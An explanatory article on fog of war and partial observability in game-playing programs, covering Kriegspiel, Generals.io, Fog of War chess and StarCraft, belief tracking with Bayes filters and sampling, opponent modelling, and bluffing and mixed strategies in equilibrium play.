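# Partial observability and fog of war in game-playing agents: what an AI can know about its rivals

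## How games hide information from their players

Fog of war is a rule in strategy games that hides any part of the map a player's own pieces or territory do not currently reveal. It is the best-known case of a broader condition called partial observability, in which a player's observations do not determine the full state of the game. Partial observability also occurs in games without a map. Poker players hold cards that the others cannot see, and players of the board game Stratego can see where enemy pieces are but not their ranks. In ordinary chess and Go, by contrast, both players see the whole board at all times.

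Under fog of war, a program can't see the whole position as it could in ordinary chess, so it has to work out which positions are possible while its rival does the same.

### From the map table to the screen

"Fog of war" is a military metaphor. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War*, published in 1832 after his death, that three quarters of what action in war depends on lies in "a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty". He never used the phrase "fog of war". Colonel Lonsdale Hale of the British army defined the term in 1896 as commanders' ignorance of the strength and position "not only of their foes, but also of their friends".

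Prussian officers had long played a game that produced both kinds of ignorance. Kriegsspiel (German for "war game") began as a table-top exercise that a nobleman, George Leopold von Reisswitz, showed to the king in 1812. By 1824 his son, a junior officer, had reworked it and added an umpire. Players now wrote orders instead of moving the blocks that stood for troops, and the umpire moved the blocks as he thought real soldiers would have carried out those orders. He put a block on the map only when both sides could see the troops it represented, and kept track of the rest himself. He could also delay a message between two players on the same side for a round or two, or give it to the enemy.

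In 1899 Henry Michael Temple applied the idea to chess in a variant called Kriegspiel, with one "s". In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) say they know of no earlier version of chess with hidden positions. Each player sees only their own pieces, and an umpire sees everything. A player proposes a move, the umpire declares it legal or illegal, and if it is illegal the player tries another. A refusal also gives the player information. If a rook cannot travel up a column that its owner thought was empty, an enemy piece may be standing there.

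Computers then took over the umpire's job. The earliest known computer game with fog of war is Walter Bright's *Empire*, from 1977. In the now common form, each tile of the map is in one of three states: never seen, seen earlier and remembered, or visible now. *Game Guide*, an article by Nebu on the official site of Blizzard's real-time strategy game StarCraft II, describes how this looks on screen. Dark areas are unexplored. Grey areas have been explored, but the player has no unit or building close enough to watch them. The player can still see terrain and known buildings there, but not enemy troop movements or new buildings. The game therefore stores what the player last saw in a grey area, which can be out of date.

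Visibility in StarCraft II depends on terrain as well as distance. A unit on low ground cannot attack enemies above it without first gaining sight of them, and smoke or undergrowth hides units inside it from those outside. A terran building called the sensor tower, however, marks units hidden in the fog with a red exclamation mark, so the player learns that something is there.

Hale's fog of war also hid a commander's "friends", but computer games mostly leave the player's own side in perfect view, which makes their fog milder than Clausewitz's. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a review for the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, points out that a commander in the usual computer game sees whatever any of their units can see. In real combat, and in many wargames that people run by hand, the commander depends on reports. A unit under surprise attack might send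 back only a rough estimate of the attacking force.

### Two games and their rules of sight

Generals.io is a browser game played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player has a base, called the general, and wins by capturing the rival's. A general or captured castle produces one unit every other turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns gains one unit every fifty turns. A player sees only the cells it owns and the eight cells around each of them (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*).

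One large exception is the public scoreboard, which shows every player's total land and total army despite the fog. In the sample that Straka and colleagues print, the player Amber has 46 units on 21 cells and Sky has 41 units on 23. These totals are exact but don't show where the units are. Amber's 46 units might be in one stack on Sky's border or spread over all 21 cells.

The fog also hides terrain only partly. In *generals.io Node.js Bot Example*, sample code for people who want to write their own player, Zhou writes that mountains and cities (called castles in the previous paragraphs) both appear in the fog as the same "obstacle". A player can therefore know that a distant cell holds an obstacle without knowing whether it is an impassable mountain or a valuable city. Straka and colleagues give their agent a similar marker, but they list generals alongside castles and mountains when describing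 it. They also write that a player must infer where the enemy general is, so the marker presumably covers only generals that the player has already found.

Jens Bæk Nielsen and Torben Osted invented Fog of War chess, or dark chess, in 1989. It is now the most popular chess variant with hidden positions; the leaderboard on chess.com listed 19,150 active players in April 2025. According to Zhang and Sandholm's description of the rules, each player sees, after every move, all the squares their own pieces can legally move to. Pawns advance straight ahead but capture diagonally, so if an enemy piece stands directly in front of a pawn, the pawn's owner learns that the pawn is blocked but not what is blocking it, unless another of their pieces could capture the blocking piece.

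Unlike Kriegspiel players, both players always know exactly which moves they may make, though they may not know whether a move is suicidal. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king, and may move their own king into an attack they cannot see. A game can also end in a draw by repetition without either player knowing for certain that this was about to happen.

Generals.io players see more of the map by holding more land. In Fog of War chess, a player can see more by moving one pawn out of a bishop's way, then lose that view a move later when something blocks the diagonal. Fog of War chess also has no scoreboard like the one in Generals.io. Programs now beat the best human players at both games.

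### Terrain, possessions, moves, intentions

Fog of war hides the terrain, such as the locations of mountains and castles, and what a rival owns, such as its land, its army and the site of its general. Games can hide these separately. *Warlords II*, a 1993 computer wargame, let players choose whether to conceal only enemy units or the map as well. Fog also hides the rival's moves, both those it made out of sight and the one it is choosing now, and its intentions, meaning the goal or plan that will guide what it does later.

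Straka and colleagues name two sources of hidden information in Generals.io: the fog, and the fact that both players move at once. Without the fog, a player would see all the terrain and everything the rival holds, and could usually work out the rival's past moves by comparing the board before and after each turn. The player still couldn't see the rival's current move before choosing their own.

Removing the fog shows a player where a rival's units are, but not what the rival plans to do with them. Suppose a stack of sixty units is marching towards the player's western border, and the player can count the units and watch every step. The stack may be coming to attack, or it may be a feint that draws defenders west while a second force strikes in the east. Both plans fit what the player sees until the moves diverge. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), an earlier paper on the game, mentions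 "true intentions and base positions" together as things that a feint can disguise. Without fog, the base is visible, but the intention is as easy to disguise as before.

Ordinary chess is Fog of War chess without the fog. Both players see every move, but strong players still spend much of their time trying to work out what the opponent is planning.

Lifting the fog indirectly helps a player work out a rival's intentions. Some plans depend on concealment, such as marching an army through unseen cells to capture the general from behind, and a rival in full view cannot surprise the player with them. The player can also rule out plans that the rival's visible army is too small to carry out. But the player still has to interpret this evidence to infer the rival's plan.

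### The vocabulary of hidden information

A game's *state* is everything true at a given moment that affects what can happen next. A *history* is the full sequence of everyone's moves that led to that state. Zhang and Sandholm distinguish the two because different histories can end in the same state. In chess, if both sides advance their king's pawn two squares and then their queen's pawn two squares, they reach the same position as if they had moved the queen's pawns first.

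An *observation* is the information a game gives one player at one moment. Over a game, a player builds up a record of its own observations and actions. An *information set* contains all the situations that would have left the player with the same record, so the player cannot tell them apart. A *policy* is a rule that uses the record to choose an action, possibly at random. Because a policy depends only on the record, it must give each action the same probability in every situation within an information set.

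The opening of Fog of War chess gives a small case that one can count by hand. White advances the king's pawn two squares, to e4. Black has twenty legal replies, and seven of them give themselves away:

- A black pawn that goes to a6, b5, d5, f5 or h5 lands where White could capture it, and so does a knight that goes to a6. White sees the piece.
- A pawn that goes to e5 stops White's own pawn. White cannot see what is there, but no other black piece could have reached that square in one move.

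The remaining thirteen replies all leave White with the same view, so White's information set contains thirteen positions. White must choose one move for all of them.

A *belief* assigns a probability to each possibility the player cannot rule out. A player who thinks that Black moves at random would give each of the thirteen replies a probability of 1/13, while one who has studied chess openings would consider a few of them far more likely. The rules about what a player can see determine the information set, but the belief also depends on what the player assumes about the rival. Revising the belief as observations come in is a separate problem.

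### The game as a mathematical object

The standard model that holds these pieces together is the partially observable stochastic game. One common way to write it is as a tuple, a list of the ingredients that specify the game:

$$G = \langle N,\ S,\ \mu,\ \{A_i\},\ T,\ \{\Omega_i\},\ O,\ \{r_i\} \rangle$$

Straka and colleagues model one-on-one Generals.io as a game of this type, and their description of the rules supplies each entry.

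| Element | Meaning | In one-on-one Generals.io |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | The players | Two |
| $S$ | The possible states | The terrain, the owner and unit count of every cell, the sites of both generals, and the turn number |
| $\mu$ | The probability of each starting state | A random map: mountains on 20% of cells, 9 to 11 neutral castles with 40 to 50 units each, and generals at least 17 steps apart |
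| $A_i$ | The actions open to player $i$ | Pass, or send half or all but one of the units on an owned cell to a neighbouring cell in one of four directions |
| $T$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | A fixed rule: the same board and the same orders always produce the same next board |
| $\Omega_i$ | The observations player $i$ can receive | Every possible combination of visible cells and scoreboard totals |
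| $O$ | The rule that determines which observation each player gets | Owned cells and their eight neighbours, plus the scoreboard |
| $r_i$ | The reward to player $i$ | +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser at the end of the game, nothing before that |

The state should include the turn number because units appear on a timetable. Two identical boards can have different futures if one is a turn away from the fifty-turn bonus.

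Play then runs in a loop. At turn $t$ the state is $s_t$, and each player $i$ receives an observation $o_t^{(i)}$ and adds it to a record $h_t^{(i)}$. Each picks an action from its policy $\pi_i$ without seeing the other's choice, and the two actions together produce the next state:

$$a_t^{(i)} \sim \pi_i\big(\cdot \mid h_t^{(i)}\big), \qquad s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ a_t^{(0)},\ a_t^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the fixed rule that replaces $T$ when transitions are deterministic. Straka and colleagues give the agent an $h_t$ that combines the current observation with a memory of earlier ones, rather than a complete record. The memory includes which cells the player has ever seen, so the agent keeps its own version of the grey areas in StarCraft II.

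The four hidden things have different places in this model. Terrain and possessions are parts of the state $s_t$. The rival's current move is one half of the pair of actions. Its intentions are in its policy, which is not an element of the tuple at all. One could change the rule $O$ so that every observation was the whole state, and the game would then have no fog whatever, yet $\pi$ for the rival would be exactly as unknown as it was. This matters for the player's own choice, because the reward it can expect depends on both policies:

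$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_i \mid \pi_i,\ \pi_{-i} \,\big]$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy of the rival. A player can proceed without knowing $\pi_{-i}$ if it looks for a policy that does well against any opponent, which is the usual approach in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. That protects it from the rival's intentions without telling it what they are.

### Imperfect information, incomplete information and chance

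Game theorists distinguish between *imperfect information* and *incomplete information*. In a game of imperfect information, the players know the rules and what each side stands to gain, but do not see all the moves or positions. In a game of incomplete information, they are unsure about the game itself, most often about what a rival wants or can do.

Generals.io and Fog of War chess have only imperfect information. Each player knows that the other is trying to capture a general or a king, and knows how the other's pieces move. Military wargames often have incomplete information as well. Goodman and colleagues note that a player may not know the capabilities of visible enemy units, and that organisers can give each side different winning conditions in the same scenario. If Blue can see every Red unit but cannot tell whether Red wants to seize a bridge or merely delay Blue's advance, Blue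 still has incomplete information.

It is therefore useful to distinguish hidden goals from hidden plans. In Generals.io, an agent knows the rival's goal but not the rival's plan. In the bridge scenario, the agent knows neither and has to infer both from Red's moves.

In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to rewrite a game of incomplete information as one of imperfect information. An extra chance move at the start picks each player's "type", including its goals, and reveals it only to that player. A rival's true objective then becomes a hidden fact in the state, like a card in a poker hand. The usual version of the method assumes that all players agree on how likely each type was at the start, which is much less reasonable for a stranger's motives than for a shuffled deck.

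Papers do not always distinguish incomplete from imperfect information. *Clear the Fog* (2018), a paper on StarCraft, uses "incomplete information" for what fog hides about the opponent's base, which is imperfect information in the stricter usage.

Chance is separate from hidden information. Backgammon uses dice but is still a game of perfect information, because both players see every roll. Fog of War chess hides a great deal from its players, although its rules have no random element. In Generals.io, only the map is randomly generated. In *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations*, a commercial wargame, chance affects what players can see, since a unit has only some probability of spotting an enemy.

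An opponent's unseen choice differs from a dice roll, although many programs treat it as one for convenience. Goodman and colleagues write that the opponent's action is not formally random, "but simply not known". Zhang and Sandholm's formal model includes chance as a player with a fixed strategy. A rival, by contrast, can adapt to what its opponent expects. A rival may also randomise on purpose, as a good rock-paper-scissors player does, and then even someone who knew its policy perfectly could not predict its next move.

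### Opponents that see through the fog

Designers have sometimes exempted a game's built-in opponent from the fog of war, letting it know where every unit and building is to make up for its weak play. StarCraft II does this openly. According to the StarCraft Wiki, the game has offered three settings labelled "Cheater" since its *Heart of the Swarm* expansion. The computer can see the player's units at all three, and two also give it extra resources.

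A claim to have beaten StarCraft II's built-in opponent should state the difficulty level. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller that uses a large language model, GPT-6, for planning. The controller won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7 and lost its only game at level 8. Level 7 is the strongest level at which the opponent does not cheat, and at level 8 the opponent has a vision advantage. One game is too few to show that this advantage caused the loss. The controller also had a smaller army at the five-minute mark, worth 900 in resources against the opponent's 1,525, and never ordered an attack.

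In 2018, *Clear the Fog* criticized earlier StarCraft research for either assuming complete information or ignoring whatever lay under the fog. An agent given complete information never has to deal with a hidden map, however well it plays. An agent can also receive this information by accident, because the software that runs a game has to store the true map. PolyEnv, an environment for training game-playing agents, addresses this with two separate functions, described in its documentation page *Maps And Fog Of War*. One returns what a single player can see and is meant as input for the agent. The other returns the complete true map, which the documentation reserves for training labels, evaluation and debugging.

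## Working out what the fog conceals

A player's belief about a hidden position goes out of date every turn, because the rival has moved, perhaps out of sight, and the player has a new observation that may not fit that belief. To update it, the player predicts how the hidden state may have changed, lowers the probability of possibilities that fit the new observation badly, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

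### The Bayes filter

This procedure is the Bayes filter. Write $b_t(s)$ for the probability that the player gives to state $s$ at turn $t$. Before looking, the player predicts the next state:

$$\bar b_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} b_t(s) \sum_{a'} \hat\pi(a' \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, a')$$

Here $a$ is the player's own action, $a'$ is an action the rival may have taken, and $T$ is the game's rule for what happens next. The term $\hat\pi(a' \mid s)$ is the player's estimate of how likely the rival is to choose $a'$ in state $s$. When the observation $o$ arrives, the player corrects the prediction:

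$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\;\bar b_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{x} O(o \mid x)\;\bar b_{t+1}(x)}$$

$O(o \mid s')$ is the chance of seeing $o$ if $s'$ is the true state. The denominator is the total probability of seeing $o$, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities sum to 1.

In Fog of War chess, the position determines what each player sees, so $O$ is always 0 or 1 and an observation can only rule out possibilities. In the earlier opening example, an observation cut Black's possible replies from twenty to thirteen.

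The rules of the game specify $T$ and $O$, but the player has to guess $\hat\pi$ or learn it from past games.

Skipping the prediction step hurts a program's play. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) describes a chess variant without captures, in which players score each turn by the probability they assign to the enemy king's true square. Some of the paper's programs assign equal probability to every square in the fog. When a king they have just seen moves out of view, they give the far corner of the board the same probability as a square next to where the king was last seen, although a king moves only one square at a time. Programs that used a neural network to estimate the king's position from the history of the game scored higher on average.

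### When a scout finds nothing

Suppose a rival's base is equally likely to be in any of four regions, A to D. A scout searches region A. If the base is there, the scout has an 80% chance of detecting it, and it never reports a base that isn't there. The scout finds nothing. The base cannot move, so the prediction step leaves the belief alone and only the correction matters:

| Region | Belief before | Chance of finding nothing if the base is there | Product | Belief after |
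|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 20% | 5% | 6.25% |
| B | 25% | 100% | 25% | 31.25% |
| C | 25% | 100% | 25% | 31.25% |
| D | 25% | 100% | 25% | 31.25% |

The products add up to 80%, the chance of an empty report before the scout set out. Dividing each product by 80% gives the last column. An empty report is evidence, and this one changes the belief about three regions the scout never visited.

A second empty search of A would lower the probability that the base is there to about 1.3%, but only if the two searches can fail independently. If cover hides the base from any scout, the second search adds almost no information.

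An army, unlike a base, can move. Suppose the player is looking for an army and thinks that each turn it has a 70% chance of staying where it is and a 10% chance of moving to each of the other three regions. One turn after the empty search, the prediction step raises the probability that the army is in region A from 6.25% to 13.75%. The player has seen nothing new, but the army may have walked in after the scout left.

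### What the scoreboard gives away

Suppose the public scoreboard in Generals.io shows a rival with 20 cells and 60 units, and the player can see 8 of those cells, which hold 12 units. The other 12 cells must hold 48 units, so no hidden stack can be larger than 48.

The rules of movement usually lower this limit, because a stack that moves normally leaves at least one unit behind. If each of the other 11 hidden cells holds at least one unit, the largest possible stack is 48 − 11 = 37. But in a tied battle the two stacks cancel out, and the cell stays with its previous owner with no units on it. Each hidden cell emptied this way raises the limit by one. Straka and colleagues mention using the totals this way to bound the army that an opponent could have stockpiled at its base.

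An agent can also learn from changes in the totals. In a one-on-one game, both players see every battle between them, because each sees the cells next to its own. If the rival's army shrinks by 45 units while its land grows by one cell, and the agent saw no battle, the rival lost those units capturing a neutral castle, which starts with 40 to 50. From then on, the rival's army should grow by one extra unit every other turn.

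All of this shows the player what is possible, but not what is likely. Even if the player knew which twelve cells the rival held in the fog, there would be more than 17 billion ways to divide 48 units among them with at least one on each cell.

### Too many positions to list

An exact Bayes filter needs a probability for every possible state, which is practical only in small games. Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian compared the number of possible states in several games in *Game-Tree Search with Combinatorially Large Belief States* (2005). In bridge, a player who has seen the dummy's cards faces about ten million possible deals. Twenty moves into a game of Kriegspiel, more than $10^{13}$ positions fit what a player has heard from the umpire. On the small map of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in the style of *Civilization*, the number is about $10^{30}$.

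The Kriegspiel figure was a conservative estimate and may be far too low. Favini's (2010) doctoral thesis on the game, *The dark side of the board*, puts the number of possibilities in a typical mid-game position at about $10^{27}$. At one byte per position, even $10^{13}$ positions would fill ten terabytes, and $10^{30}$ would need a billion billion terabytes. In Fog of War chess, there are rarely more than a million possible positions, so Obscuro, the program by Zhang and Sandholm, can usually store them all.

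Hidden moves add a difficulty beyond size. In bridge and poker, the players see each other's actions and the uncertainty comes from a random deal, so a program can quickly check whether a deal fits what has happened and work out how probable it was. In Kriegspiel, the rival's moves are hidden. To check whether a position is possible, a program has to find a sequence of moves that leads to it and agrees with every announcement, which on average takes exponential time.

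Guessing such sequences at random soon stops working. If each announcement rules out half of the rival's possible moves, then after twenty moves by each side, a randomly guessed sequence has about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting all the announcements.

### Sampling a few positions

One remedy is for the program to take a small sample of the possible positions. It treats each one as ordinary chess, uses a normal chess search to estimate how good each of its moves would be, and plays the move with the highest average estimate across the sample.

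Parker and colleagues tried three ways of collecting the sample in Kriegspiel, with thirty seconds for each move:

- The *latest-only* program used random boards that fitted the umpire's most recent announcement and ignored everything earlier.
- The *full-history* program kept a pool of up to 20,000 boards that fitted every announcement so far. It had time to evaluate about 350 of them per move.
- The *hybrid* program also kept a full-history pool, but when the pool ran low it filled the gap with latest-only boards.

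*Game-Tree Search* and *The Role of Imperfect Information*, a book chapter by the same three researchers, report the results. Against an opponent that moved at random, the latest-only program won 39% of its games, the full-history program 63% and the hybrid 65%. Nearly all the other games were draws, which are common in Kriegspiel. In 1,669 games against the full-history program, the hybrid won 13.3% and lost 10.7%.

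Adding boards that might contradict earlier announcements slightly improved play. The three researchers had disagreed beforehand about whether it would. Their explanation is that late in a game, almost any board that fits the latest announcement could have arisen somehow, so it probably fits the earlier ones as well. Favini's explanation is that the pool is tiny compared with the number of possible positions, and because each turn's pool grows out of the last one, the program permanently loses many real possibilities. Fresh boards bring some of them back. Both explanations could be true, and the match results do not distinguish between them.

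A pool can also run out. If no stored board fits a new announcement, the full-history program has nothing to evaluate and plays a random move. Particle filters, the standard sampling version of the Bayes filter, can run out of states in the same way. They move each sampled state forward with a guessed action for the rival, drop the states that conflict with the new observation and copy the rest. *SkyNet* (2026), a paper on planning with hidden information, notes that methods of this kind substantially improve play but add a lot of computation.

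Sampling has another flaw, which more samples would not fix. The search treats each sampled board as a game in which both players see everything. Finding out where the enemy is, or misleading the enemy, gains a player nothing in such a game, so the search undervalues moves that do either.

### Tracking only what is possible

A program can also record only what is still possible, without assigning probabilities. Favini's first Kriegspiel program, Darkboard 1.0, summarised the set of possible positions in an array of 64 bytes, one for each square. Each byte recorded which types of enemy piece might be on that square and whether it might be empty. When the opponent moved, the program added each possible piece to every square it could have reached. When one of Darkboard's own pieces crossed a square, the program removed the possible enemy pieces from that square.

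The summary always includes the true position, but it also includes many that could not have arisen, because it does not record which possibilities exclude each other. Darkboard 1.0 reached the top twenty on the Internet Chess Club, and at the 2006 Computer Olympiad it beat an improved version of Parker and colleagues' sampling program 6–2. The two programs also judged positions differently, so the compact summary may not be why Darkboard won.

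In *Modeling Uncertainty*, Morenville and Piette (2025) tested whether probabilities help in games where players can see where the pieces are but not what they are. Their program keeps a list of possible identities for each hidden piece, along with the number of pieces of each kind. In Stratego, a piece that moves cannot be a bomb or the flag, so if every enemy piece but one has moved, the last one must be the flag.

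In one version, the program filled in the hidden identities at random, subject to these constraints. In the other, it first used an algorithm called belief propagation to estimate how probable each identity was, then sampled accordingly. Morenville and Piette gave both versions to two kinds of search program and played 1,000 matches for each pairing:

| Game | Search program | Wins with constraints only | Wins with estimated probabilities |
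|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Stratego | Simple random playouts | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Mini-Stratego | Tree search | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| Goofspiel (a bidding card game) | Simple random playouts | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Goofspiel | Tree search | 49.1% | 50.9% |

The finer probabilities gave no consistent advantage. With 1,000 matches, chance could easily produce gaps of this size. The choice of search program mattered much more. In Goofspiel, tree search won about 80% of its matches against simple playouts.

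Both games are small, which limits the result, and Morenville and Piette expect probabilities to matter more where uncertainty lasts longer. The estimated probabilities also came only from the constraints, with an identity treated as likely if it appeared in many of the arrangements still possible. They did not account for how players behave, such as where people tend to put their flags. The experiment therefore shows that more careful counting added little, but it did not test whether a good model of the rival would have helped.

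### Learning to predict the hidden part

A program can learn such a model from past games. In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018), Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues at Facebook built a "defogger" for the original StarCraft by training a neural network on about 59,000 recorded games between people. A replay shows both what each player saw and what was really there, so the network could learn to predict the true state of the game from a player's view. It estimated how many enemy units of each type were in each large square of the map, at that moment or up to thirty seconds later.

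Most StarCraft programs at the time remembered where they had last seen each enemy unit and deleted the record if they looked again and the unit had gone. This rule ignored the fact that a unit that has left one place is probably somewhere else. Synnaeve and colleagues compared their network with this rule and several others using the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real units that the predictions find. A perfect score is 1. For hidden units fifteen seconds ahead, the best simple rule scored 0.26 and the network 0.48. The simple rules did better on buildings, scoring 0.88, because one building often proves that the enemy must have another. The network scored 0.94.

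Next they gave the predictions to an existing StarCraft program and played 1,820 games in each setting. The program normally won 61% of its games:

| Information given to the program | Used for choosing what to build | Used for moving the army | Used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the present | 62% | 57% | 59% |
| Prediction 5 seconds ahead | 66% | 61% | 61% |
| Prediction 30 seconds ahead | 59% | 50% | 49% |
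| The true state, with no fog | 66% | 57% | 72% |

The five-second prediction was as useful as the truth for choosing what to build. Prediction errors tend to cancel out over time in building decisions, because the program can build the right units a little later. They don't cancel out in battle, where a prediction that is too low at one moment and too high at the next makes the army attack and then retreat, losing units both times.

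Bad predictions cannot fully explain the poor results with army movement, because even giving the program the true state lowered its win rate there, to 57%. Synnaeve and colleagues had left the program's rules unchanged, and its developers had tuned those rules for play with normal vision. More accurate beliefs can make a player worse if its decisions depend on the old errors.

Learned prediction has since become much stronger. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego better than the best people. Stratego allows more than $10^{33}$ arrangements of the hidden pieces. Ataraxos uses a neural network to guess the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, and then compares moves using the sampled arrangements.

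The value of a belief about positions depends on how thick the fog is. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) reports experiments in which a map of likely positions raised a basic learning agent's return in thin fog from 68% to 84% of the game's value. The map largely replaced a separate module for inferring the opponent's current subgoal. In thick fog, agents with that module still came out 0.6 goals ahead.

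### Every belief contains a guess about the rival

Sampling, constraints and learned prediction all have the same weakness. To compare moves, a program has to weight the hidden possibilities, and the right weights depend on what the rival tends to do. Weighting every possibility equally does not avoid the problem.

In the Generals.io example, if every way of dividing the 48 hidden units among the twelve cells were equally likely, the chance of a hidden stack of 20 or more would be only about 1.5%. That figure is correct only for a rival that scatters units at random. A player can move only one stack per turn, so anyone preparing an attack has good reason to gather units in one place. An agent that used equal weights would almost ignore the most serious danger. The upper limit of 37 units in a stack holds however the rival plays.

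Favini ran into this problem with a later Kriegspiel program. It generated possible boards from statistics on where people place each kind of piece, taken from about 12,000 online games. Those statistics were quite accurate, and one regular player's knights were easy to locate ten moves into a game. But the program placed each piece separately, while people place their pieces to protect one another, so the generated positions were easier to attack than real ones. The program won fewer than 2% of its games against an older one, partly for this reason and partly because it chose the moves in its simulated games almost at random.

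A poker example from *The Role of Imperfect Information* shows how the weights can change a decision. A player with a pair of nines raises, and the opponent raises again. The player models this opponent as re-raising only with hands that win at least 60% of the time, so very few of the 1,225 possible hands keep much weight. An ace then appears among the shared cards, the opponent bets again, and the player folds. Folding is sensible if the model is right, but if the opponent raises with any hand, the bets carried no information and the player has folded a good hand.

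More evidence does not always correct a wrong model. Some programs keep a library of strategies and use Bayes' rule to estimate which one a rival is following. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out that such a program can assign nearly all the probability to a single strategy even when a mixture of them describes the rival exactly. Suppose the library contains one player who attacks early in 80% of games and another who does so in 30%, while the real rival does so in half, as a mixture of the two would. If the program starts with equal probabilities for the two players and sees 20 early attacks in 40 games, it will assign a 99.6% probability to the 30% player.

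Programs that learn by playing against themselves can misjudge human opponents. Ataraxos's network learns which pieces an opponent like Ataraxos would have in each place, but people play differently. To help it cope with unfamiliar positions, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training, a common technique called dropout. Ataraxos coped well enough to beat the most successful human player in the game's history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. In a separate test, the researchers trained a version with both sides' pieces set up at random. It played worse, partly because it learned to make "bad assumptions" about opponents' pieces.

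Murphy measured this kind of error in InfoChess by comparing two quantities. The *entropy* of a belief measures how uncertain it is. The *cross entropy* measures how surprising the truth would be, on average, to someone who held that belief:

$$H(p, q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $q$ is the belief and $p$ is the true distribution of the king's position. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. A confident but wrong belief has low entropy and high cross entropy. In most match-ups, entropy and cross entropy stayed close, so the learned beliefs were about as uncertain as they should have been. The two diverged against a reinforcement-learning agent. Murphy suggests that this agent moved its king to positions to which the belief model gave low probability. The model had been trained only on games in which kings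 moved at random, so none of those games showed a player trying to hide its king.

Murphy could measure the mismatch because the experimenter knows where the king is. A player during a game knows only what it has seen. The mismatch it can measure from its observations is never larger than the real one and is often smaller. If one belief puts the king in the left corner of the fog and another puts it in the right, both predict that the player will not see it next turn, so when the king does not appear, the player cannot tell which belief was wrong.

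## What a rival knows, and why it changes the best move

A player can know the whole position and still choose the wrong move, because the result of a move often depends on what the rival believes. In a game that the Fog of War chess program Obscuro played against itself, White's bishop captured on d6, a square that Black defended. White knew the whole position, and no white piece protected the bishop. In ordinary chess, Black would have taken it. But as Zhang and Sandholm explain, Black did not know where the white queen was. It might have been guarding the bishop from d1, so Black could not recapture without risking its queen.

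### A bluffing game

A much smaller game shows how such a bluff works. An attacker is strong or weak with equal chance, and only the attacker knows which. It can retreat or threaten. If it threatens, the defender can yield or fight. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses:

| Attacker | Retreats | Threatens, defender yields | Threatens, defender fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | 1 | 2 |
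| Weak | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Without fog, the defender sees the attacker's strength. It yields to a strong attacker, which gets 1. It would fight a weak attacker, so a weak attacker retreats and gets 0. The attacker averages 1/2.

With fog, a strong attacker should still always threaten, since both outcomes beat retreating. The open question is how often a weak attacker should bluff. If it bluffs with probability $q$, Bayes' rule gives the defender's belief that a threatening attacker is strong:

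$$p = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 q} = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

Yielding costs the defender 1. Fighting costs it $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$ on average. The two are equal when $p = 3/4$, which happens when $q = 1/3$. At any lower bluffing rate the defender should yield, and at any higher rate it should fight:

| How often the weak attacker bluffs | Belief in strength after a threat | Defender's best reply | Attacker's average |
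|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | Yield | 1/2 |
| One time in three | 75% | Either | 2/3 |
| One time in two | 67% | Fight | 1/2 |
| Always | 50% | Fight | 0 |

The defender's best rate of fighting is 1/3. If it fights with probability $f$, a bluff earns the weak attacker $(1-f) - 2f = 1 - 3f$ on average, which is zero when $f = 1/3$. If the defender fights less often, weak attackers gain by always bluffing, and if it fights more often, it loses too much to strong attackers. An attacker who knows that the defender always yields or always fights averages 1.

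So the weak attacker bluffs one time in three, and the defender fights one threat in three. These policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, which means neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone.

The fog raises the attacker's average payoff from 1/2 to 2/3, but only strong attackers gain. Their average rises from 1 to 4/3 because the defender can't rule out a bluff and so sometimes fights them. Weak attackers average 0 with or without fog, since their bluffs only break even.

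The weak attacker knows everything about the position in both versions of the game, but its best move depends on what the defender knows. If the defender can see the attacker's strength, the attacker must retreat. Under fog, the attacker can bluff, and it should bluff every time against a defender who yields too readily.

### Randomising on purpose

A *mixed strategy* is a policy that chooses between moves at random. The randomness matters as much as the rate. A defender who fought every third threat would fight at the right rate, but an attacker who noticed the pattern could bluff safely two times out of three.

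Fog of War chess has no random element, so all the uncertainty comes from the players' choices. An opponent who knew a player's fixed policy could predict every hidden move and would in effect be playing ordinary chess, while the player still couldn't see the whole board.

White needs to randomise as early as the second move. Suppose White opens by advancing the c-pawn two squares, and Black does the same with the d-pawn. White's pawn now attacks Black's, and the white queen has a clear path to a4. From there it would attack the black king along the diagonal Black has just opened, and Black would not see the queen. No black move answers both the threat to the pawn and the possible threat to the king. According to Zhang and Sandholm, White gains almost a full pawn on average by usually developing a knight and occasionally playing the queen move. The occasional queen move makes the knight move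 stronger, much as occasional bluffs make real threats more effective.

Obscuro sometimes loses to this queen attack itself. In 10,000 games against itself, ten lasted no more than six moves a side, and all ten ended with such an attack. One of them ended on White's third move because Black ignored the danger. Zhang and Sandholm argue that most or all of these quick losses are probably part of optimal play, since a player who always guarded against the queen would give up too much elsewhere. As Black, Obscuro answers with the d-pawn in fewer than 1% of games. As White, it opens with the d-pawn in 66% of games and the c-pawn in 30%.

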